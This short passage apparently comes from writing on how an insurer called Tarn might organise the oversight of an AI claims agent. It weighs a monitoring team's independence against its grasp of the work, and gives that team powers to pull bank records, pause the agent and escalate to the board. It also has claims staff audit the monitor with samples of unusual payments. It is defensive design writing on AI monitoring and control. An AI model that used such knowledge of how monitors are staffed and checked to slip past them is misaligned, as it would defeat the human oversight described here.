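
A safety team can be so separate that it no longer understands the work. Tarn's technology office might set up a monitoring team that never speaks to the claims staff, so that their targets don't sway it. The team would be free to report that the agent had paid out on a cancelled policy, but it might not recognize that a policy had been cancelled. It would be better for the team to spend time in the home division while someone outside the division decides the team's pay and promotions. The team should also be able to get payment records straight from the bank, pause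 the agent, and take a dispute to the board without going through the head of claims.

The technology office runs the database and the monitoring, so it also needs someone to check its work. Claims staff are well placed to do this. Each month they could choose 50 payments they know to be unusual and ask the monitoring team to show that its system received and examined every one.
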